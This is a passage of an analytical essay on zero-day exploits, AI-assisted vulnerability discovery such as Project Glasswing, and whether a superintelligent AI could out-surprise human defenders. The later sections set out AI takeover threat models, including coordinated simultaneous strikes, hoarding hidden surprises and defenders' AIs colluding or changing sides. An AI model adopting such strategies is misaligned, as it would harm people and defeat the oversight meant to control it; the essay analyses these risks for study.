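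An attacker who uses an exploit to cause visible damage gives up most of the time it could otherwise go undetected. Soon after Stuxnet came to light, Iran attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco and reached 30,000 of its workstations. Aramco noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days.

More recent figures measure how long intruders stay in a victim's network before someone detects them. The median was 14 days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant. SecurityWeek gives 146 days for 2015. Defenders appear to have become much quicker, though part of the fall probably comes from ransomware criminals, who reveal themselves when they demand payment. For espionage, the median was still 122 days in 2025. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that maintains access to network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

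Catching the intruder does not always expose the exploit. Kutscher notes that companies normally keep activity logs for only 90 days. A company that finds a spy after 400 days may have no record of how he got in, and he can use the same flaw against somebody else. All these averages leave out attacks nobody has detected, so the true averages must be longer.

### After the fix

A zero-day exploit can work more than once. One attack can reveal the flaw and lead the maker to fix it, but the fix protects only the computers whose owners install it. In terms of the four steps of adaptation, the defenders have then devised a counter but still have to spread it.

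Organisations are often slow to fix a flaw after it becomes known. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the American government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty product, and every 43 days half of those still exposed fix it. After six months, about 550 would still be open to attack.

Some computers never get the fix. Ablon and Bogart classed 13 of BUSBY's exploits as "immortal" because the maker no longer updated the product. Another 21 worked only on older versions because programmers had unknowingly removed the flaw while rewriting the code. Axelrod and Iliev describe Chinese military espionage that victims frequently discovered but that continued for years because many targets had not installed fixes for widely known flaws.

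Disclosure can even increase an exploit's use. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000 once it became public. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the fix in July 2025 and three more after it. The later groups lacked surprise in the strict sense, since any administrator could have read about the flaw, but they needed only victims who had not yet acted.

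Attackers have also become much faster. Google estimates that the first known exploitation of a flaw came an average of 63 days after the fix in 2018, one day before it in 2024, and about seven days before it in 2025. These averages cover only exploited flaws, which are a tiny minority. They also count from the earliest exploitation that investigators know of, which may be why seven days is so much shorter than the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitraş found by searching old records.

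*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports newer figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Attackers are known to have used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploited flaws came from those that already had a fix, which attackers may be studying with the help of AI. Their averages only just support this, since already-fixed flaws account for a little over half of the increase. Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 3 already-fixed flaws a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026.

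An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. The agent was working for the defenders, but finding the flaw left anyone who did not install the fix within days worse off.

### A steady supply of new zero-days

Attackers should be using fewer zero-days over time if the class is wearing out as makers fix old flaws and write safer code. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Early 2026 averaged 11 a month, a rate that would produce about 130 over a full year. The counts include only zero-days that someone caught, so a rise could also mean that defenders were getting better at catching them.

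Some targets have become harder to attack. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a historic low, and Charrier and colleagues think better protection is working, although attackers may also be hiding better. Business software and network equipment made up a record 48%. Much of that equipment can't run the monitoring programs that protect an ordinary computer. Better browser defenses seem to have pushed attackers toward targets they can still breach.

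Charrier and colleagues traced at least 10 of the 2025 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups, or about one every five weeks. BUSBY's 207 exploits over 14 years average about 15 a year, and its researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Both sets of exploits appeared more often than once every 43 days, the time defenders typically need to deal with a flaw they have been told about. A well-staffed attacker can therefore develop new exploits faster than an ordinary organisation deals with known flaws, which is what a long series of surprises requires. However, most of these exploits only give access to information or to a network, and few come close to changing the course of a rivalry.

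One surprise may also help produce the next. In a 2025 campaign using the BRICKSTORM malware, Chinese spies stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. They could search any stolen code for new zero-days to use against the companies' customers.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders search important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. For comparison, Herr and colleagues' records covering four major products over eight years contain 5,233 flaws of every kind.

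Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. People checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious.

Fixing them went far more slowly. By 22 May the volunteers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said this was because most of the reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

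Later counts are hard to compare because they use different totals. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the 9 November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the last row from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

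| Date in 2026 | What the total covers | Total | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| 8 September | All of Anthropic's findings | 26,153 | 202 |
| 9 November | All of Anthropic's findings | 37,966 | 217 |
| 30 November | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 |

The September and early November rows make the maintainers look worse than they are, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed most of those findings. Even so, in every count at least five in six flaws had no confirmed fix. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

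Companies that own their code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers using a weaker public model fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks. As with the weapons in Ukraine, adaptation was faster where the people who found the problem could also change the design.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the data fishy, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unfixed flaws would endanger users, which is fair, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how much the flaws matter. VulnCheck, a company that sells information on vulnerabilities, found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. That is about 0.5%, roughly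 twice Google's figure for all flaws disclosed in 2026, though two cases are too few to show a real difference. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

In May 2026 Google identified a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that Google believed the group had developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. The Next Web reports that the group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. Google warned the software's maker, so the exploit lost its value before the group could carry out its plan.

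### Sparse and dense search

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that AI will eventually leave attackers with no zero-days. An attacker can use only the flaws it has found that defenders have not. Until recently, both sides had too few skilled people to examine more than a little of the world's software, so they rarely found the same flaws, and attackers could keep using nearly all of theirs. AI makes it possible to search nearly all the code, which Chauvin calls dense search, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers will have none left to use.

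Progress toward that end is uneven. Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders search equally well, their finds are independent, and defenders immediately fix every flaw they find.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's finds | Also found by defenders | Attacker's remaining stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
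| 80% | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

As search improves, the attacker's stock of zero-days first grows fivefold, then shrinks, returning to its original size only when each side finds 95% of the flaws. Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, has found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it has reviewed. In this example, that would leave an equally capable attacker with more than three times as many zero-days as it had when search was sparse.

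The defenders' position is better than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, as Chauvin points out, two sides using the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, so their finds are unlikely to be independent. If their finds were identical, the attacker's stock would be empty at any level of search. Second, the defenders got the strongest model first, although that head start is limited. Aspen Digital cites an assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute that a Chinese model that anyone can download was only four to seven months behind the best.

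Slow fixing makes the defenders' position worse. If each side finds 80% of 1,000 flaws but defenders have fixed only an eighth of theirs, the attacker can still use 720 of its 800. Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be dangerous for this reason. Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so owners who delay installing it are in more danger than before defenders found the flaw. Owners sometimes have good reason to wait, since a faulty update can shut down a company's computers, as one from the security firm CrowdStrike did in 2024.

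Attackers have so far lacked the time to exploit most of the flaws that become public. According to Chauvin, about 4,000 flaws received the highest severity rating in 2025, 17 times as many as the American government added to its list of exploited flaws. AI that writes exploits could let attackers use many of the rest.

Some organizations that find flaws are also shortening the time they keep them secret. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, will cut the time before it publishes flaws to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. Shorter deadlines put pressure on makers, but secrecy will give less protection to an owner who takes 43 days to install a fix.

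### Will stronger models keep finding more?

Chauvin's conclusion depends on the supply of severe flaws running out. On the opposing view, which he considers reasonable, each stronger model will find more elaborate flaws that earlier models missed. Attackers with the newest model would then always have flaws to exploit, and each new model would make old code unsafe again, even if that code had passed every previous check.

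He replies that most severe flaws are easy to spot once someone reads the right piece of code. He thinks Mythos found so many largely because nobody had ever searched most of those projects. That is plausible for neglected open-source code but less so for Firefox, which thousands of people have searched for years. Mozilla had already tried an earlier Anthropic model on Firefox 148, and Mythos found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150. Unless Mozilla searched much harder the second time, the stronger model accounts for most of the increase. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* notes that Mozilla still thinks AI could eventually end the era of zero-days.

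Running later models on the same code could test Chauvin's estimate that Mythos found 75% of the flaws in that version of Firefox. If the estimate is right, about 90 flaws remain, so finding several hundred more would show that it was too high. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the November version is better at finding flaws, but a higher test score does not measure how many are left in code that an earlier version has already searched.

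Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Google counted more than 1,500 in AI-related software alone in the first eight months of 2026, many of them in programs that barely existed a few years earlier. Chauvin proposes having AI check code before release, so that new products reach users with few flaws. This would also avoid the slow process of getting millions of owners to install a fix, but it would not protect equipment already in use that nobody will update.

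## Whether a superintelligent planner could produce surprises faster than defenders adapt

AI already finds flaws in software much faster than people fix them. Some writers on AI risk expect a superintelligence to create the same kind of gap in politics and war, so that people would still be trying to understand one surprise when the next one came. Others think planning gives much less power over the world than this would require.

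### The case for the planner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other areas is large enough for it to dominate the world. Bostrom thought an AI could gain that advantage through six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money.

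Much depends on how fast AI improves, because a lead that grows slowly gives rivals time to catch up. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reader discussion of part of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if it became 1,000 times more productive. He thought an AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise.

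Another reader suggested that the United States briefly held such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have defeated it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people can predict the result of a conflict with a superintelligence without predicting its moves. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out their book's argument, which uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but everyone knows it will win. They think even an AI at the level of a moderate human genius would beat humanity, since it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. Kraus (2025), in *The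 Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes another of their comparisons, a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

In chess, however, both sides start with equal forces and must move on their turn. Rome never learned to predict Hannibal either, but it had more men and could decline to fight him. The cavalry would lose mainly because of two centuries of engineering and industry, so the comparison assumes the AI already has the weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to get them quickly.

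In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without exotic weapons and without being much cleverer than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so on his assumptions the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to buy more computers. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the internet. If he is right, the attacker would have an enormous number of planners working in parallel.

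Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, rejects a simple model in which a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire after landing with a few hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from states with similar technology. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to moderate advantages in technology, experience and diplomacy. Disease did not help Albuquerque, and even if it cost the Aztecs and Incas 90% of their strength, he argues, the Spaniards were still vastly outnumbered.

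That last reply leaves out the tens of thousands of local allies who fought beside the Spaniards. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion that Grace led that an AI would find such allies too. But a technological gap does not always end in conquest. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind in ships and guns. It had time to buy, copy and reorganise, and it kept its independence.

### The case for the defenders

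Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will outdo people at hacking, engineering and at least parts of science, but doubt that it will have much of a lead in long-range strategy, which they compare to weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a date months away neither can do much better than the seasonal average. They think politics and business are similarly chaotic, so a plan that depends on many moves and countermoves will go wrong however clever the planner is.

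They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. They argue that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because all the scores fall within a narrow human range. Heads of large companies also scored higher than heads of small ones, who averaged about 0.4, so intelligence may matter more as the job gets bigger.

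Their argument about practice is better. A chess program can try a move, see what follows, and go back to try another, but nobody can rerun a war. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time and a plan of 100 steps 0.6% of the time, so a system learning by trial and error would almost never see a long plan work.

Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was current, and their remark that this kind of learning had achieved little outside games is out of date. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A campaign of surprises may also need less foresight than Barak and Edelman assume. Hannibal and Napoleon invented most of their tricks as they went, so they could see the result of one before planning the next. A reader of the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one brilliant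 long-term strategy, whereas the title implies that none exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, think the main limits on AI lie outside the technology itself. Methods are invented, turned into products and adopted at different speeds, and in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can lag decades behind invention. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous change. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, their main disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is over the assumption that a more capable system is more or less automatically a more powerful one. People who fear superintelligence make this assumption, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't take it for granted and look to institutions and regulation for safety.

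*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. The argument about adoption also does not cover attackers, who need no approval to use an AI, whereas a hospital may need years of approvals. Slow adoption would also hold back the defenders' countermeasures.

The military record also favors defenders because victims that survived the first blows often recovered, even when they were less inventive than the attacker, since each successful attack taught them something about how the attacker worked. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that AI will improve in many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment will let anyone impose total dominance. He expects that checking discoveries and manufacturing goods will take years in many cases. His subject is rivalry between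 states, and he concedes that the picture could change if AI did cross a single, profound threshold. The military record may also be a poor guide to a superintelligent planner, because its attackers all thought at about the same speed as their victims.

### Five quantities

Much of this dispute depends on five quantities: how many distinct surprises the planner can find, how much each one gains, how fast the gains shrink, how long each takes to prepare, and how fast the defenders adapt. The planner keeps the initiative if it can prepare each new surprise before the defenders adapt to the last one, and it wins if the total gains are large enough.

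A superintelligent planner's main advantage would probably be the number of surprises it could devise, because finding weaknesses is largely a matter of search. AI has already multiplied the number of known software flaws. Nobody knows how many comparable weaknesses armies, markets and governments have, or how many of them an attacker could reach. A planner that finds a gap in a country's defences still needs the means to exploit it.

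Intelligence can improve the choice of target and moment, but the gain from each surprise also depends on the force available to exploit it. Ludendorff could have gained more from his breakthrough in March 1918 by choosing a clear objective, as a better planner would have done. Hamas's raiders in 2023 had too few men to hold the ground they reached, and no plan could have supplied more. How much force an AI would have depends on how much people hand over to it. Karnofsky expects people to deploy AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving them control of large numbers of robots and weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect deployment to be slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

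Attackers and defenders both influence how fast the gains from surprise shrink. A clever attacker can choose surprises with little in common, so that learning from one doesn't help the defender against the next. It can do much less about defences that work against almost any surprise, such as reserves, spare capacity and refusing to fight. Refusing to fight kept Rome's losses low under Fabius.

Preparation involves both thinking and doing, and AI mainly speeds up the thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer chip switches work far faster than brain cells, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing Operation Spiderweb. The table shows how long a project of that length would take if an AI did the thinking 1,000 times faster and everything else took as long as before.

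| Share of the time spent on thinking | New length of an 18-month project |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 90% | 1.8 months |
| 99% | 6 days |
| 100% | 13 hours |

A mathematical proof belongs in the bottom row because nobody has to build anything. Much software work is also close to the bottom, while smuggling drones across Russia is nearer the top.

The two sides disagree about how much laboratory work would slow a superintelligence down. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares think it would rely on simulations, get more out of existing data, build in wide margins for error and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. He grants that this could save a great deal of time but doubts that it would make a wholly new technology easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. An AI could also run many projects at once, but each would need its own materials,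 helpers and secrecy, and hundreds of millions of planners could soon be waiting for the same few factories.

The attacker's intelligence has the least effect on how fast the defenders respond. The attacker can slow them by striking at a bad moment or by choosing an attack that is hard to diagnose. Otherwise, their speed depends on their own organisation and tools, and on whether something has already put them on alert.

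### General alarm

One surprise may put the victim on guard against attacks of entirely different kinds. This general alarm would weaken a chain of surprises even if each one were new. In the earlier example, where gains shrink by a tenth each time and each later surprise has an 80% chance of success, the expected total gain was about 36. If alarm lowers that chance to 60%, the total falls to about 22.

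A surprise can cause broad alarm even without an attack, as it did when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. According to *Warning Shots*, Congress had passed an act within a year that put billions of dollars into American education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss as fantasy the idea that a large enough shock would make the world respond competently. They note that the COVID pandemic raised the possibility that a laboratory leak had killed millions, yet in August 2025 researchers in most places were still free to make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. They also argue that a superintelligence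 would give no warning. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker AI, and people might conclude that they needed a smarter one.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, published in 2026, lists conditions that a shock must meet to produce an effective response, such as coming early enough, happening suddenly and having an identifiable cause. It also has to make an impression, and technical skill alone doesn't ensure that. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and the resulting queues at petrol stations led the White House to get involved. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but its value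 as a warning about AI is limited because nobody has confirmed whether AI played a part.

These writers ask whether a shock would make governments stop developing more powerful AI, but a victim can become harder to surprise without such a drastic response. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors and passengers knew to resist hijackers, regardless of what Washington did about Iraq. But the public knew about those attacks within minutes. Azar Gat's list suggests that surprise gets harder once a war has begun, but people might not realise for some time that an AI had started one.

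Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate how much people would react on the way to superintelligence. In their book's story, companies widely deploy a superhuman AI with no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI when disasters follow. But Anthropic has already withheld one model from the public and given it to people defending important software. Mazarr expects a long series of smaller AI incidents first. Those incidents would give defenders practice, but they might also make people so used to them that the next one alarms nobody.

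### Defenders with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman think the contest would pit an AI with long-term goals against people who have powerful AI tools, such as programs that write secure software, rather than against unaided people.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for this. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs could beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since chess programs improved sharply with AlphaZero, presumably because the human partners no longer helped. A reader in Grace's discussion described a match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program called Rybka, lost to Stockfish 3.5 to 0.5. Rybka's rating was about 3050 and Stockfish's about 3290, which implies that Stockfish would score about 3.2 out of 4 against Rybka alone. Naroditsky therefore made no visible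 difference, though four games are a very small sample.

If the same holds outside chess, much depends on how far the defenders' AI trails the attacker's. Estimates from late 2026 put the best models anyone can download about three months behind the best closed ones overall, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

Defenders can also pay to use the closed models, so many would be less far behind. But a company's strongest model may be unreleased, in which case everyone outside the company is further behind than the published figures indicate. The effect of a lag also depends on how fast the models improve. If the best models' ability at some task doubles every six months, defenders who are three months behind have about 70% of the attacker's ability, but if it doubles every month, they have an eighth.

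The defenders' AI would also have to stay on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would not know how to steer any of these systems well enough, and that the systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies would not help if their AIs had common goals that people did not share. Kraus replies that AI may be easier to control than these arguments suggest, and that even imperfect control could prevent widespread collusion.

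A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. If 1,000 independent systems knew of a plan and each had a 0.5% chance of revealing it, the plan would stay secret less than 1% of the time. But copies of a single model are far from independent and might all make the same choice.

One critic of MIRI's essay *The Problem* thought that three years of roughly human-level AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, because superhuman AI would arrive in a world that already knew about capable AI and was using it. Another reader replied that humanity is like a city raising a dragon. What the city learns from a harmless young dragon may not apply once the dragon can burn the city, and the city has to handle the grown dragon correctly the first time.

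### Software and institutions adapt at different speeds

AI would speed up some of the four steps of adaptation more than others. Suppose a country takes one week to notice a new kind of attack, four to diagnose it, eight to devise a counter and 26 to spread it, or 39 weeks in total. If AI makes the first three steps ten times faster, the total is still about 27 weeks. A software company can spread a counter by sending out an update, although many users take weeks to install it. Changing a law, retraining an army or buying new equipment takes longer.

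Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that very fast AI progress will create problems much faster than human institutions can handle, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. An attacker that can choose its targets would benefit. It could aim at whichever important institution learns most slowly, so that institution's speed would matter more than the defenders' average.

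Not every slow institution is a good target, however. A pensions office may take two years to change its procedures, but an attacker would gain little by defeating it. People can also protect themselves before they understand an attack, as the Romans did by staying in the hills. Mazarr wants societies to prepare by building spare capacity and practising how to keep working when their usual systems fail.

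Both sides would depend on physical work, the attacker to build its surprises and the defenders to deploy their countermeasures widely. In Ukraine, engineers had prototypes that could catch Russia's jet-powered drones well before the army had enough of them. If AI made it easy for everyone to devise new surprises and countermeasures, the side that could build faster might keep the advantage, regardless of which side had the better ideas.

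### Saving every surprise for one day

An attacker that launches all its surprises at once does not need a chain, because the defenders have no time to learn from one before facing the others. In the earlier example, where gains start at 10 and shrink by 30% each time, five surprises in a row brought only 28 of the 50 needed to win. Launching all five on the same day, before the gains can shrink, would bring the full 50.

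Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave in roughly this way, like people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait until they see a chance to act together. Japan came close to releasing its surprises all at once in December 1941, when it attacked Hawaii, Malaya and the Philippines within hours of each other. It won almost everywhere, but the attacks together were too small to end the war.

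The main objection is that untested plans fail. If each of the five surprises has an 80% chance of working, all five will work only about a third of the time. An attacker that strikes in sequence can correct its mistakes, as the American navy eventually did with its torpedoes, but it loses that chance if it launches every surprise on the same day.

An attacker could compensate by preparing more surprises than it needs, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point about margins for error. With ten surprises instead of five, the chance that at least five work would be more than 99%, assuming they fail independently. But if all ten rest on the same wrong belief about how people will react, they may all fail. MIRI's side says people will have one chance to control a superintelligence, after tests that can't reproduce the real situation. A superintelligence planning one decisive blow would have the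 same problem.

Hoarding also risks discovery. Suppose each prepared surprise has a 5% chance per year of being discovered. The chance that five all stay hidden is 77% over one year and 46% over three. With ten surprises, those chances fall to 60% and 21%. A single discovery might set off a general alarm. Rivals may also act before they have proof. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* observes that a state about to face a superintelligence may consider preventive action, even war, because it could be too late to act afterward.

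If the blow is large enough, defenders can't rely on learning quickly afterwards, only on what they prepared beforehand. Mazarr's model is the Cold War, when neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation, because enough of the other side's nuclear forces would have survived. Dispersed and duplicated systems would likewise raise the total an attacker needs above 50. The threat of retaliation might help defenders less, since it deters governments that have cities to lose, and it is much less clear what would deter an AI.

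### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of the dispute is about what "superintelligence" means. Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as something better than every human at almost every mental task, including strategy. It would plan better than people by that definition, but Barak and Edelman could agree and still doubt that better planning gives much of an advantage.

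The supply of surprises also depends on what counts as one. A factory can produce them for years if another 10,000 drones of a known type count as a new surprise, but the supply may be small if each one must exploit something the victim never considered. The meaning of "defeat" varies too. Karnofsky uses it to mean an outcome in which AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Few of the victims in the military record were defeated by that standard, so an attacker seeking that outcome would need much more from its surprises than Hannibal or Japan did.

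Other disagreements are about facts, and researchers could test some of them now. They could give AI agents parts of real engineering projects and measure how much time the agents save. They could have one AI attack a simulated network and an older one defend it, to see how much a lag of three or six months weakens the defense. Barak and Edelman ask for experiments on how randomness affects AI systems of different strengths. If their main claim is right, the stronger system's advantage should shrink as a game becomes longer and less predictable.

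It is also a question of fact whether AI progress will jump suddenly, and whether the defenders' AI would stay loyal once it could safely change sides. But the evidence that would settle these questions may come too late to use.
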